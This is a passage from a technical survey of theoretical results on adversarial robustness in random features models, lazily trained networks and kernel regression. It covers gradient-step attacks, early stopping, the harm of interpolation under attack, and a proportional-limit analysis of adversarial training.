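The cross term 2rM‖θ‖ is about 25% larger than under an attack with the same radius at every input. For random features, Mehrabi and colleagues use a first-order approximation for small r:

AR ≈ M² + 2r √E[((f⋆(x) − f(x))² + τ²)‖∇f(x)‖²].

They computed the curves for inputs on a sphere of radius √d with d = 10, a target made of a linear part and a random quadratic part, noise variance 4 and 250 to 1000 features. They used a sample of 500,000 inputs to approximate unlimited data. Ordinary and adversarial risk both fell as the width grew, but the curve of best pairs of the two did not get shorter. Even the widest models had to give up some ordinary accuracy to reach their lowest adversarial risk.

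The noise in the test labels explains much of this. It doesn't affect the fit, but it gives even the true function a residual that the attack can enlarge. Shrinking the true function by a small fraction s raises the ordinary risk in proportion to s² but lowers the cross term in proportion to s, so a slightly flatter function has lower adversarial risk whatever the width.

Without noise, the tradeoff can disappear. For a linear target of slope 1 and inputs with equal variance in every direction, the multiple c of the true function has a risk under attack of (|1 − c| + rc)² for c between 0 and 1. When r is below 1, this risk is smallest at c = 1, which is also the best choice without an attack. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the tradeoff can also be absent in classification. For two Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction and Euclidean attacks, one linear classifier minimizes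 the risk both with and without an attack.

### The function that the network starts from

A lazily trained network computes f₀ + g, where f₀ is its function at random initialization and g is the learned correction. For a quadratic network with independent output weights of variance 1/m, f₀ has a gradient energy of about 4, or 1/‖B‖² after normalization. This energy is proportional to the square of the scale of the initial output weights.

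Dohmatob and Bietti state that lazy training of the first layer adds the whole of this energy to that of the neural tangent model and leaves the test error unchanged. For complete training on unlimited data, these statements can't both be true. The correction can represent the starting function f₀, with vⱼ equal to half of aⱼwⱼ. The best correction therefore cancels f₀ and fits the target, so the trained network is the same function as it would be without f₀. Their proof uses the gradient of the correction alone, which is larger because the correction also has to cancel f₀.

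The starting function does survive when something keeps the weights from moving all the way. Dohmatob and Bietti analyse this case for random features, with a ridge penalty on the change in the output weights, which also serves as a stand-in for early stopping. Write the penalty as λm‖a − a₀‖², where a₀ are the starting weights. Along a direction in which the features have second moment κ, a fraction

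λm / (κ + λm)

of the starting weights remains. For σ(z) = z² − 1, κ is close to 2 in nearly every direction. A penalty of λm = 2 thus leaves half of the starting weights and a quarter of their gradient energy, which adds 1/(4‖B‖²) to the normalized gradient energy and the same amount to the normalized test error. As the penalty goes to zero the extra terms vanish, and as it goes to infinity the model stays at its untrained state.

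With limited data, part of the start can survive complete training as well. If there are more parameters than samples, gradient descent stops once the network fits the labels, and the remainder of the starting function is

f₀(x) − K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ f₀(X).

This is zero at the training inputs but not elsewhere. The second term is a kernel prediction of f₀ from its values at n points, which in high dimension recovers only the low-degree part of f₀. The high-degree part and its gradient therefore remain almost intact at new inputs.

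Starting from zero output avoids the loss of robustness caused by the starting weights. In a random features model, this can be done by setting the output weights to zero. When the first layer is also trained, zero output weights would block its training, because the gradient in wⱼ is proportional to aⱼ. The usual solution is to start with pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel, as in Bombari and colleagues' network. Smaller starting weights only partly help, since the surviving energy falls with the square of their size.

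A related effect appears outside the lazy regime when the training inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Each gradient step changes a first-layer weight vector by a linear combination of training inputs, so the part of the vector orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random starting value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, 2023) proves that trained networks have large gradients in directions orthogonal to the subspace, and that smaller starting weights or a penalty on the squared weights makes the networks more robust to perturbations in these directions.

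### Attacks on untrained networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, were the first to show that networks with random starting weights are vulnerable to attacks of small Euclidean length. They studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost every such network and any fixed input x, moving x along the gradient by a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, changes the sign of the output.

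Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed the condition on shrinking layers for two-layer networks and showed that one step is enough. Their argument is simplest for a smooth activation and inputs of length √d. With output weights of ±1/√m and first-layer weights of length about 1, three quantities matter:

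- The output is a sum of m independent terms of size 1/√m, so it is of order 1.
- The gradient also has length of order 1.
- The second derivatives are at most of order 1/√d in any direction, up to logarithms, so the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d.

The function is therefore nearly linear over a wide region around x, and a step of constant length along the gradient, about 1/√d of the input's length, is enough to change its sign. The result holds for widths m below an exponential in d. For the ReLU, whose gradient is discontinuous, the proof requires m to be at least of order d log² d and at most about exp(d^0.24). A step along the fixed direction Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ also works for the ReLU, so the same direction can be used to attack different inputs.

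*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any constant depth, provided that the layer widths are polynomial in one another. Some limit on depth is necessary, because a random network whose depth grows polynomially in d can be almost constant, as the paper also shows, and perturbing the input then does not change the sign of the output. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives a version for two-layer networks in which m and d both grow, without an upper limit on the width.

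On Gaussian inputs, these networks are no more fragile than they have to be, because the Poincaré inequality rules out a much smaller average gradient for outputs of order 1. But the theorems hold for every fixed input, so they also hold for any distribution of inputs that does not depend on the weights. As Daniely and Schacham stress, this includes data for which a robust classifier exists, and on such data the fragility comes from the random weights rather than the task.

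### One gradient step against lazily trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether trained networks keep this nearly linear behaviour. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that lazily trained ones do. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(⟨wⱼ, x⟩, 0),

with inputs of length 1, fixed random signs aⱼ and standard Gaussian starting weights wⱼ. The theorem rests on these conditions:

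| Quantity | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Weight movement | every wⱼ ends within C₀/√m of its start, for a constant C₀ |
| Width | m at least d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24) |
| Attack | one gradient step of length of order 1/√d |

For a given input, with high probability over the random starting weights, the step changes the sign of the output for every network within the permitted distance. The error under attack is therefore at least 90% for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere, for an attack radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds however the network reached its weights, so it also covers adversarial training that stays within the same distance.

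The proof compares how much moving the weights can change the output and the gradient. At the start, the output is of order 1 and the gradient has length of order √d. Moving each of the m neurons by C₀/√m changes the output by at most C₀, which can be enough to fit the labels, and the direct change to the gradient is also at most C₀. The movement also switches some neurons on or off, but only about √m of them, and their effect on the gradient is small compared with √d. After training, the gradient still has length at least √d/4 and the output is of constant order, so a step of order 1/√d is enough to flip the output's sign.

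The large gradient is therefore left over from initialization. The theorem assumes independent signs aⱼ, so it does not cover networks whose neurons are paired to cancel at initialization. With such pairs, the initial gradient is zero, and the same estimates give a gradient of constant order after training. To first order, a step of length 1/√d then changes the output by only about 1/√d. Earlier work by Gao and colleagues assumed that robust networks exist in the lazy regime. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false, and they describe the remaining differences between the two settings, including tied output weights, as potentially unimportant. But if the tied weights make the initial output zero, they matter a great deal, because they also remove the large initial gradient.

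Pairing neurons so that the network's output starts at zero can't help when the target has a gradient of order √d. A target that varies by a fixed amount over uniform inputs of length 1 has such a gradient. Pairing is useful for data such as well-separated classes, which a function with a small gradient can fit.

The width conditions are also far from those met in practice. With all constants set to 1, d^2.4 is below exp(d^0.24) only when d exceeds about three million. For realistic sizes, the evidence is experimental. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1000 to 100,000 neurons to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped training if any neuron moved beyond the permitted distance. All the networks had a test error below 1%, and the smallest successful attack, relative to the length of the input, shrank like 1/√d, as predicted.

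A second experiment used adversarial training and moved the weights back inside the permitted distance after every step. With 1000 neurons, accuracy under attack fell sharply to zero once the radius exceeded about 5/√d. With the radius fixed at 0.2 for the full images, accuracy under attack rose from zero to nearly perfect as the permitted distance increased past about 25/√m.

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the robust networks could stay close to their starting weights. For m = 1000, they had moved each neuron's weight vector by as little as about 0.8 from a starting length of 28, or 3%. The experiment also used an unpaired start, so some of that movement may have served to remove the starting function.

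Training outside the lazy regime does not guarantee robustness either. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Srebro and co-authors study two-layer ReLU networks on clustered data with weakly correlated cluster means. Gradient flow finds networks that generalize well but are vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist.

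## Ridge penalties and early stopping in kernel regression

A kernel method can avoid fitting noise if its ridge penalty is strong enough or its training stops early enough. In 2026, Hou and colleagues calculated how closely a model should fit its training data under attack when the dimension d is fixed and the number of samples n grows. A very wide network that stops training at the right time reaches the lowest adversarial risk that any method can guarantee, up to a constant. If training continues until the network interpolates the data, the risk grows without bound.

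### The lowest achievable risk

Inputs come from the unit cube, with a density bounded above and below by positive constants. The risk compares the prediction at the attacked input with the true value at the original input:

AR = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (f(x + δ) − f⋆(x))² ].

This leaves out the noise in the test label, so the true function has zero risk at r = 0. The target has smoothness s, which roughly means that its derivatives up to order s have a bounded mean square. Functions of this kind form a Sobolev space. Over all such targets, the best guarantee is of order

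r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The term with n is the usual error of regression without an attacker. Suppose a method learns the components of the target with frequency up to k and ignores the rest. The part it misses has a mean square of about k^(−2s). The method learns about k^d components, and the noise it fits along with them adds an error of about τ²k^d/n. The two errors balance at k = n^(1/(2s+d)), where both are of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

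The term with r appears because the correct answer stays fixed while the input moves. If s is at least 1, a typical target changes by an amount of order r over a distance r, so even the true function has a risk of order r². Rougher targets can change by r^s. A flatter prediction would change less, but it would have to differ from the target by about as much as the change it avoided.

For d = 2, s = 2 and n = 1000, the term with n is 0.01, ignoring constants, so an attack starts to matter at a radius of about 0.1. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) gives a rate of the same form for Hölder classes, which define smoothness by the largest change in a derivative instead of the derivative's mean square.

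### When to stop training

Ridge regression can reach this rate because a bound on a function's norm also limits how much an attacker can change its output. For d of at least 2 and s above d/2, the largest squared change in a function g within distance r of an input, averaged over inputs, is at most a constant times r²‖g‖². The adversarial risk is at most twice the ordinary error plus twice this change. Hou and colleagues use a penalty of λ = n^(−2s/(2s+d)) and then replace the fit with the nearest function whose norm is within the bound assumed for the target.

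Early stopping does the same for the NTK. The NTK of a ReLU network with biases has the Sobolev space of smoothness (d+1)/2 as its function space, whatever the depth. Its eigenvalues, divided by n, therefore fall with frequency like k^(−(d+1)). Training for time t fits the components for which this number is above 1/t, which means frequencies up to t^(1/(d+1)). To stop at the best frequency, n^(1/(2s+d)), training must end at

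t = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

This is the stopping time in Hou and colleagues' theorem, which applies when s is above d/2. A rough calculation shows why the same time works under attack. A component of frequency k has a squared gradient of about k² times its squared size, so noise fitted up to frequency k has a mean squared gradient of about τ²k^(d+2)/n. At the best k this is of order n^(−(2s−2)/(2s+d)), which goes to zero when s is above 1.

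Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared stopping at time t with ridge regression at λ = 1/t in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. For example, ridge regression fits 50% of a component with eigenvalue n/t, and early stopping fits 63%. Early stopping always fits at least as much of each component as ridge regression, and at most 30% more. Ali and colleagues derive from this that, for any features, the error in the fitted coefficients is at most 1.69 times as large as with ridge regression. By the same inequality, the squared norm of the early-stopped function is between 1 and 1.69 times that of the ridge function. In a linear model the norm is the length of the gradient, so the gradient an attacker can exploit is at most 30% longer with early stopping than with ridge regression.

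The best stopping time depends on s, which users rarely know. Hou and colleagues also give a method that doesn't need s. It fits ridge regressions with a range of penalties and picks the strongest penalty whose fit differs from the less penalized fits by no more than noise would explain. It then removes frequencies above about 1/r from that fit. The method reaches the best rate up to a factor of log⁵ n, but the user must know r. When s is at most d/2, the target can be unbounded, and no method can reach the best rate for every radius at once.

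### What happens if training continues

Suppose the target is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise. A ball of radius r around a fresh input contains about n·r^d training inputs, up to a constant that depends on d. An interpolator passes through all of their labels, so its value at each of these inputs is the noise there. The attacker moves the fresh input to the training input with the largest noise. For N Gaussian noise values, the largest square is about 2τ² log N, so the adversarial risk is at least of order

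τ² log(n·r^d).

With n·r^d = 1000, the approximation gives a largest squared noise of about 14 times the noise variance (the exact average is nearer 12). A nonzero target makes little difference as long as it is bounded, because the largest noise eventually exceeds any bound. Hou and colleagues prove the result for the minimum-norm interpolator with Gaussian noise, as n·r^d goes to infinity. In this limit, the interpolator does worse than always predicting zero, which has bounded risk.

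The bound also holds for networks that have not quite finished training, if the training time t exceeds n^(1+6/d). Training last fits the component with the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Hou and colleagues show that this eigenvalue is proportional to the smallest distance between two training inputs. For random inputs this distance is typically about n^(−2/d), so fitting everything takes time of order n^(1+2/d), up to logarithms. The theorem requires more time because two inputs are occasionally much closer than this.

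Ordinary error suffers much sooner. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, studied inputs on a d-dimensional sphere. Their results imply that the ordinary error of NTK regression stays above a constant multiple of τ² once t passes order n^(1+1/d), or if the ridge penalty is below order n^(−(1+1/d)). For a target with s = 1.5, the times compare as follows, ignoring constants:

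| Event | Training time | Value for d = 2, n = 1000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best stopping time | n^((d+1)/(2s+d)) | 63 |
| Ordinary error no longer goes to zero | n^(1+1/d) | 32,000 |
| The logarithmic bound under attack applies | n^(1+6/d) | 10¹² |

The last time is far beyond any realistic training run, but in this example harm begins long before it.

### Benign overfitting and the spiky kernel

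Overfitting is benign if a model interpolates noisy labels and its ordinary error still converges to the lowest possible value. Common kernels don't allow this when the dimension is fixed. With n training inputs in d dimensions, a smooth function that passes through a wrong label stays wrong over a distance comparable to the spacing between inputs, n^(−1/d). There are about n such regions, each with a volume of about 1/n, so the total error doesn't shrink as n grows. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) extended the result beyond kernel methods. For a range of smoothness levels, it holds for every interpolator whose Sobolev norm is within a constant factor of the minimum, even when the norm doesn't come from a kernel.

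Haas and colleagues found a way around this by adding a narrow spike to the kernel:

k(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + nλ·exp(−‖x − x′‖/w).

If the width w is much smaller than the smallest distance between training inputs, the spikes add almost exactly nλI to the kernel matrix. Away from the training inputs the spikes vanish, and the prediction is K(x,X)(K(X,X) + nλI)⁻¹y, which is ridge regression with penalty λ. At each training input, the spike adds the difference between the ridge prediction and the label, so the model interpolates. Its ordinary error can still match the best rate up to a factor of log² n. Haas and colleagues made a similar change to a network by adding a small, rapidly oscillating sine wave to the ReLU. They trained 20,000 neurons on 15 noisy points, and the network fitted all the labels and came close to the lowest possible test error.

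Under attack, the spikes are no help. Hou and colleagues prove that the NTK with added spikes of width n^(−3/d) has the same logarithmic lower bound as the plain NTK, because the attacker can move the input onto the worst spike within reach. (They print the weight of the spike as n^(−1/5), which corresponds to λ = n^(−6/5). By Haas and colleagues' threshold this penalty is too weak when d is 5 or more, so the formula has probably lost a factor of n. The interpolator fails under attack with either weight.)

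Such a spike may be hard to find in practice. For d = 2 and n = 1000, the spikes are about 0.00003 wide, while neighbouring training inputs are about 0.03 apart. The spikes have almost no effect on the gradient at a fresh input, so an attack that follows the gradient would probably miss them. Adversarial risk assumes an attacker who always finds the worst point, which is realistic here mainly if the attacker has the training data.

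### Limits for every interpolator

The argument from local noise uses nothing about kernels. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, turned it into a bound for all interpolators, including deep networks. Interpolation adds a third term to the best achievable risk:

| Training inputs within the attacker's reach, about n·r^d | Added risk |
| --- | --- |
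| Far below 1 | of order n·r^d |
| Around 1 or more | at least a constant |
| Above a multiple of log n | of order log(n·r^d) |

When n·r^d is small, it is roughly the probability that the attacker can reach any training input. These rates are the best possible. If an optimal non-interpolating method's predictions are changed only at the training inputs, or in tiny regions around them, the ordinary error keeps its optimal rate and the adversarial risk rises by no more than the minimum given in the table.

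In the earlier example with d = 2, s = 2 and n = 1000, the best method keeps its ordinary rate against attacks up to a radius of about 0.1, while an interpolator keeps it only up to about 0.003.

The same rates hold for a model that comes within a constant multiple of τ of every label. The damage disappears if the model may miss labels by a large enough multiple of √(log n), but this is a very weak form of interpolation, which even the true function satisfies because the largest of n noise values is only about τ√(2 log n).

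For a fixed attack radius r, more data makes an interpolator less robust, because the ball of radius r around each input contains more noisy labels. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Their example uses the target x + cos(3x) on the interval from −2 to 2, with noise variance 0.5 and r = 0.1. As n grew from 80 to 300, the median adversarial risk of an interpolating local polynomial method rose from 1.233 to 2.246, while the risk of an ordinary local polynomial fit fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

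The noise alone can account for the increase. The attacker's interval covers 5% of the inputs, or about 4 training points at n = 80 and 15 at n = 300. The largest squared noise averages 1.23 among 4 points and 2.22 among 15. This estimate ignores the slope of the target and the variation in the number of points in the interval, so the close agreement is partly luck.

A higher dimension makes interpolation less harmful, since the radius at which the risk stops converging, n^(−1/d), grows with d.

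### Experiments

Peng and Yang also compared methods on the target x³ − x with 80 samples. These are medians over 100 runs:

| Method | Risk without attack | Risk at r = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local polynomial | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, moved to within 0.3 of each training label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Interpolating local polynomial | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer ReLU network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

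The first two methods differ only at the training inputs, so near-interpolation causes the entire gap between them under attack. The network's result varied widely between runs.

On real data, they trained a network with three hidden layers to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1000, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The error under an attack that could shift each input by 0.1 of its range rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The ordinary error was lowest at epoch 30 and the adversarial error at epoch 20. Hou and colleagues' theorem gives the same stopping time for both, but it ignores constants, so it allows for a somewhat earlier stop under attack.

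Hou and colleagues solved the NTK training equation for a sine curve in one dimension, a sine of the average of five inputs, and data on the progression of diabetes. In all three cases, the adversarial risk fell and then rose with training time. A ReLU network with 100,000 neurons and ten training points showed the same U-shape.

They take the rise as confirmation of their lower bound, which is convincing in one dimension but not in five. A five-dimensional ball of radius 0.05, the largest they used, has a volume of less than two millionths, so with a few hundred samples, almost no such ball contains a training input. The risk without an attack rises too, so ordinary overfitting probably explains much of the increase in five dimensions.

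They also tried to repair the overfitted models by smoothing, which meant evaluating the model at random Gaussian shifts of the input, discarding the most extreme predictions and averaging the rest. With shifts of standard deviation 0.1, this kept the risk stable in one dimension even after very long training, but it performed poorly on the other two datasets. A likely reason is that smoothing needs many nearby training points so that their noise cancels. With 400 samples, an interval of 0.1 on either side of the input contains about 80 points. In five dimensions, the typical shift has length 0.22, and a ball of that radius contains about one point.

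### Benign overfitting in high-dimensional linear models

Overfitting can be benign in high dimension without artificial spikes. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression with inputs that vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. The minimum-norm interpolator learns the target from the strong directions and fits the noise with the weak ones, which does little harm to predictions on unperturbed inputs.

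Let T be the total variance of the inputs in the weak directions. The weak parts of the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and have squared length T, so the slopes needed to fit the noise add up as they do with orthogonal inputs, giving a squared gradient of order nτ²/T. If τ² is much larger than T/n, the ordinary error goes to zero while the adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed r, even though the true function has a bounded slope. Without noise, the interpolator's coefficient vector is a projection of the true one, so the interpolator is never steeper than the true function.

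The divergence can be very slow. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, T is about n^(3/4) and τ² is 1/log n, so the squared gradient grows like n^(1/4)/log n. Ignoring constants, that is only about 2.3 at a million samples.

Hao and Zhang also prove a tradeoff for ridge regression when the input variances and the target's coefficients both decay slowly. Any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary error larger than the interpolator's by a factor that goes to infinity. They conclude that the two risks can't both be small, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because the interpolator's error goes to zero and the ridge error may also go to zero, only more slowly.

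Their extension to two-layer networks in the lazy regime makes assumptions about the target that, Hou and colleagues object, effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model. The theorem requires d to be much larger than n, m to be much larger than d², and the target to be a linearized network whose weights lie within a constant distance of the starting weights. It also requires ‖x‖²/d to go to zero. Under the paper's scaling, this makes the target go to zero while the noise variance stays constant, so predicting zero would be nearly optimal with or without an attack. The theorem shows that fitting noise makes the network steep, but it reveals little about networks trained on a target that does not go to zero.

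Peng and Yang add that results for one particular interpolator can't rule out a more robust one. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved that adversarial training can produce such an interpolator. On two noisy clusters, the trained linear classifier can fit all the noisy labels and still have nearly optimal risk under moderate attacks. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference from their own result to the low noise level in that setting.

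### Where the local argument stops

A ball of radius r is likely to contain a training input only if n is at least about r^(−d), which is 10³⁰ samples for r = 0.5 and d = 100. For any radius below 1, this number grows exponentially with d, whereas n grows only linearly with d in the proportional limit. With Gaussian inputs and d = 1000, even the nearest training inputs are about 45 away from a fresh input, so an attack of radius 1 can't move it to a training input and that input's label. Interpolators in this limit are vulnerable because of their gradient, which sums the slopes that fit the individual noisy labels.

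Ridge penalties reduce this gradient as well. Take an infinitely wide random features model with the centred ReLU on the benchmark, with n = 1.6d. Ridge regression adds nλ to the kernel's built-in penalty of 0.09. The standard formulas for linear ridge regression then give these values, with the noise in the test label included again:

| nλ | Test error | Squared gradient | Adversarial risk, r = 0.1 | Adversarial risk, r = 0.5 |
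| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (interpolation) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.69 |
| 0.03 (best without attack) | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 (best at r = 0.5) | 1.06 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| Predicting zero | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At r = 0.1, the penalty that minimizes ordinary test error is also close to the best under attack. At r = 0.5, both the interpolator and the model tuned for ordinary test error do worse than predicting zero. Only a much stronger penalty does better than predicting zero, and the best penalty is about 20 times the one that minimizes ordinary test error.

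## Adversarial training of random features models

In ridge regression the user chooses the penalty strength λ, whereas in adversarial training the attack creates a penalty whose strength depends on how well the model fits. In 2022, Hassani and Javanmard calculated the effect of this attack-induced penalty on a random features model in the proportional limit. They concluded that a high degree of overparameterization can hurt robustness, and kept that conclusion in the version published in the *Annals of Statistics* in April 2024.

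Their setting is the benchmark problem with a general noise variance: standard Gaussian inputs and labels y = ⟨β, x⟩ + ε with ‖β‖ = 1. The model has m centred ReLU neurons with random first-layer weights of length one. Training chooses the output weights a to minimize

(1/2n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))².

Training uses the worst perturbation of each input within radius r, the attacker at test time uses the same radius, and there is no ridge penalty. The model is linear in a, so each term of the training loss is a maximum of convex functions and the whole problem is convex. Any failure of the trained model therefore comes from the objective, not the optimizer.

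By the theorem, the adversarial risk of the trained model converges to a deterministic limit as n, d and m grow in fixed proportion. This limit depends only on m/d, n/d, r and τ².

### The proof in four steps

The analysis replaces the attack on a fixed network with an increase of about r‖∇f(x)‖ in the absolute error at x. This approximation holds if no output weight is larger than about √(log d / d), which Hassani and Javanmard prove for the trained weights. For technical reasons, they add a tiny ridge penalty and send it to zero after taking the limit in d.

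**Making the gradient term equal across samples.** The squared gradient length is close to its mean G² at nearly all inputs, whatever the permitted output weights. This matters for training because the output weights depend on the training inputs. With eᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ), the training loss becomes

(1/2n) Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + rG)² = ½·mean(e²) + rG·mean|e| + ½r²G².

The proven share of exceptional inputs shrinks only like 1/√(log d), which is still 0.38 at d = 1000, ignoring constants.

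**Replacing the features.** Next they replace the ReLU features σ(Wxᵢ) with the Gaussian features μ₁Wxᵢ + μ₂uᵢ, one sample at a time, while keeping the G of the real network. A model trained on the other n − 1 samples is independent of the sample being replaced, and the effect of adding that sample depends mainly on two numbers. The first is that model's prediction on the sample, which is nearly Gaussian for both kinds of features because it sums many weakly dependent terms. The second measures how far the sample can move the fit, and it concentrates around the same value for both kinds. Each replacement changes the expected minimum loss by much less than 1/d, so all n together change it by a vanishing amount.

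An earlier proof by Hu and Lu, for training without an attack, assumed an odd activation with three bounded derivatives, but the ReLU is neither odd nor smooth. Hassani and Javanmard instead use a central limit theorem by Goldt and colleagues. That theorem requires the sum of the output weights to stay below about √d, so they also apply their tiny penalty to that sum.

Proving that the two trained models have equal test errors takes a further argument, because equal training losses alone don't imply it. If the test errors differed, requiring both models to have a test error no higher than the midpoint would raise the minimum loss of one problem and leave the other's unchanged. But the equivalence also holds for the constrained problems, so their minimum losses must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that the test errors differ.

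**Reducing the problem to five numbers.** With Gaussian features, one can write the labels as a linear function of the features plus independent noise. Let a₀ be the output weights with the lowest ordinary test error, and M₀² that error. Its limit is

M₀² = τ² + ½(√(b² + 1.45) − b), with b = m/d − 0.64.

The second term is what a model of finite width loses even with unlimited data. It is 0.45 at m = d and 0.14 at m = 3d. If z is the distance of a from a₀, rescaled by the square root of the feature covariance, the training residuals are w − Γz, where w is the noise and Γ an n × m matrix of independent standard Gaussians. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier uᵢ for each residual turns training into a problem of the form

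min over z, max over u of uᵀΓz + ψ(z, u),

where ψ is convex in z and concave in u. (The residuals are a further set of variables in the minimization.)

The convex Gaussian min-max theorem applies to such problems. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi developed it in 2015 from an inequality that Gordon had proved in 1988. In the limit, the problem has the same optimal value, and the same length of z, as the simpler problem

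min over z, max over u of ‖z‖gᵀu + ‖u‖hᵀz + ψ(z, u),

where g and h are vectors of n and m independent standard Gaussians. The nm random entries of Γ have given way to n + m. In the simpler problem z and u matter mainly through their lengths, so one can optimize over their directions explicitly. This leaves a minimum over two numbers and a maximum over three:

| What the number tracks | Symbol in the paper | Role |
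| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance of the fitted weights from a₀, measured by its effect on predictions | α | minimized |
| Gap between the residuals on the training samples and those the model would have on fresh samples | τ_g | minimized |
| Length of the vector of multipliers, the total pull of the samples on the fit | β | maximized |
| Rate at which the training loss rises with G, equal to r(mean\|e\| + rG) | γ | maximized |
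| Combined pull of sampling noise and the gradient penalty on the weights | τ_q | maximized |

(The β and the two τ's in this table have nothing to do with the target's coefficients or the label noise.)

The random first layer matters only through the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. The final objective is convex in the two minimized variables and concave in the other three, so a simple gradient method solves it quickly. The solution gives the ordinary test error M² = M₀² + α² and the average gradient norm G, from which the risk formula gives the limiting adversarial risk. The hard part of the theorem is finding the values of M and G that training produces.

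The solution also describes the individual training residuals. Each depends on the residual the model would have at that input if the sample had been left out of training. If this leave-one-out residual is below a threshold, training reduces it to exactly zero; otherwise, training only shrinks it. The threshold comes from the term rG·mean|e|, which has a kink at zero, like the lasso penalty that sets some coefficients to zero. An adversarially trained model therefore fits some of its noisy labels exactly on clean inputs, and the equations give the fraction of labels fitted this way.

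### The risk curves

Hassani and Javanmard compared the formula with gradient descent on the adversarial training loss for d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5, with attack radii from nearly zero to 2. The simulated risks lie very close to the curves. (The figure's caption puts the number of trials per point at 100 and the text at 20.)

These are the main shapes of the curves as m/n increases:

| Setting | Adversarial risk |
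| --- | --- |
| r close to 0, τ² = 0.5 | peaks at m/n = 1; lowest at infinite width |
| n/d = 3, no noise, r up to 0.5 | lowest at a finite m/n above 1, then rises |
| n/d = 3, τ² = 0.5, r up to 0.05 | lowest at a finite m/n above 1, then rises |
| n/d = 3, r of 1 or more, three noise levels | rises to a peak above m/n = 1, then falls, but stays above 1 + τ² |
| r = 0.1, n/d = 100 or 1000, one of the noise levels | rises over the whole range |
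| r = 0.1, n/d of 10 or more, another noise level | lowest at m/n below 1 |

As r grows, the peak moves towards higher m/n. The value 1 + τ² is the risk of predicting zero everywhere, so at every width a model trained against an attack with r ≥ 1 does worse than a model that ignores its input.

The first row needs a qualification because Hassani and Javanmard drew the curve without an attack using a very small positive r, for numerical stability. They report that the curve reproduces Mei and Montanari's result, but for wide models a vanishing attack and no attack lead to different interpolators. Gradient descent on the ordinary training loss reaches the interpolator with the smallest output weights. With any positive r, the training loss also contains G, so as r shrinks to zero its minimizer approaches the interpolator with the smallest average gradient norm. The two interpolators have almost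 the same test error at m = 2n and n/d = 3, but the difference grows with width, and only the first has its lowest test error at infinite width.

### Why extra width can hurt

A wide random features model can fit its labels in two ways. Its linear component can learn the target, which requires a slope close to 1, or its nonlinear part can fit each label separately, the way interpolators fit noise. Adversarial training penalizes the gradient that each produces, and the two penalties depend differently on width.

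Learning the target adds about 1 to G² at any width. Memorizing adds less as the network grows, because the nonlinear parts of the m neurons act as m independent noise features. When m is much larger than n and d, fitting n labels of variance 1 + τ² with these features requires output weights with ‖a‖² ≈ n(1 + τ²)/(μ₂²m). These weights add ¼‖a‖² to G², which is about 4.1·n/m on the benchmark.

A model that memorizes every label without learning any slope has a training loss of ½r²G², or about 2r²n/m, so the minimum training loss goes to zero as m/n grows. Since the loss is never less than ½r²G², the trained model's G must also go to zero. Its linear component then vanishes, and its predictions at fresh inputs are close to zero. Its adversarial risk therefore tends to 1 + τ², the risk of predicting zero, for every positive r. Under weak attacks the curves must eventually rise to this value,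 and under strong attacks they fall towards it from above, as in Hassani and Javanmard's plots.

A wide enough network can withstand every attack on its training set by memorizing the labels. Moving a training input by r hardly changes the network's nonlinear part, because r is a tiny fraction of the input's length, √d. The network therefore still predicts the memorized label under attack, but memorization doesn't help it on new inputs.

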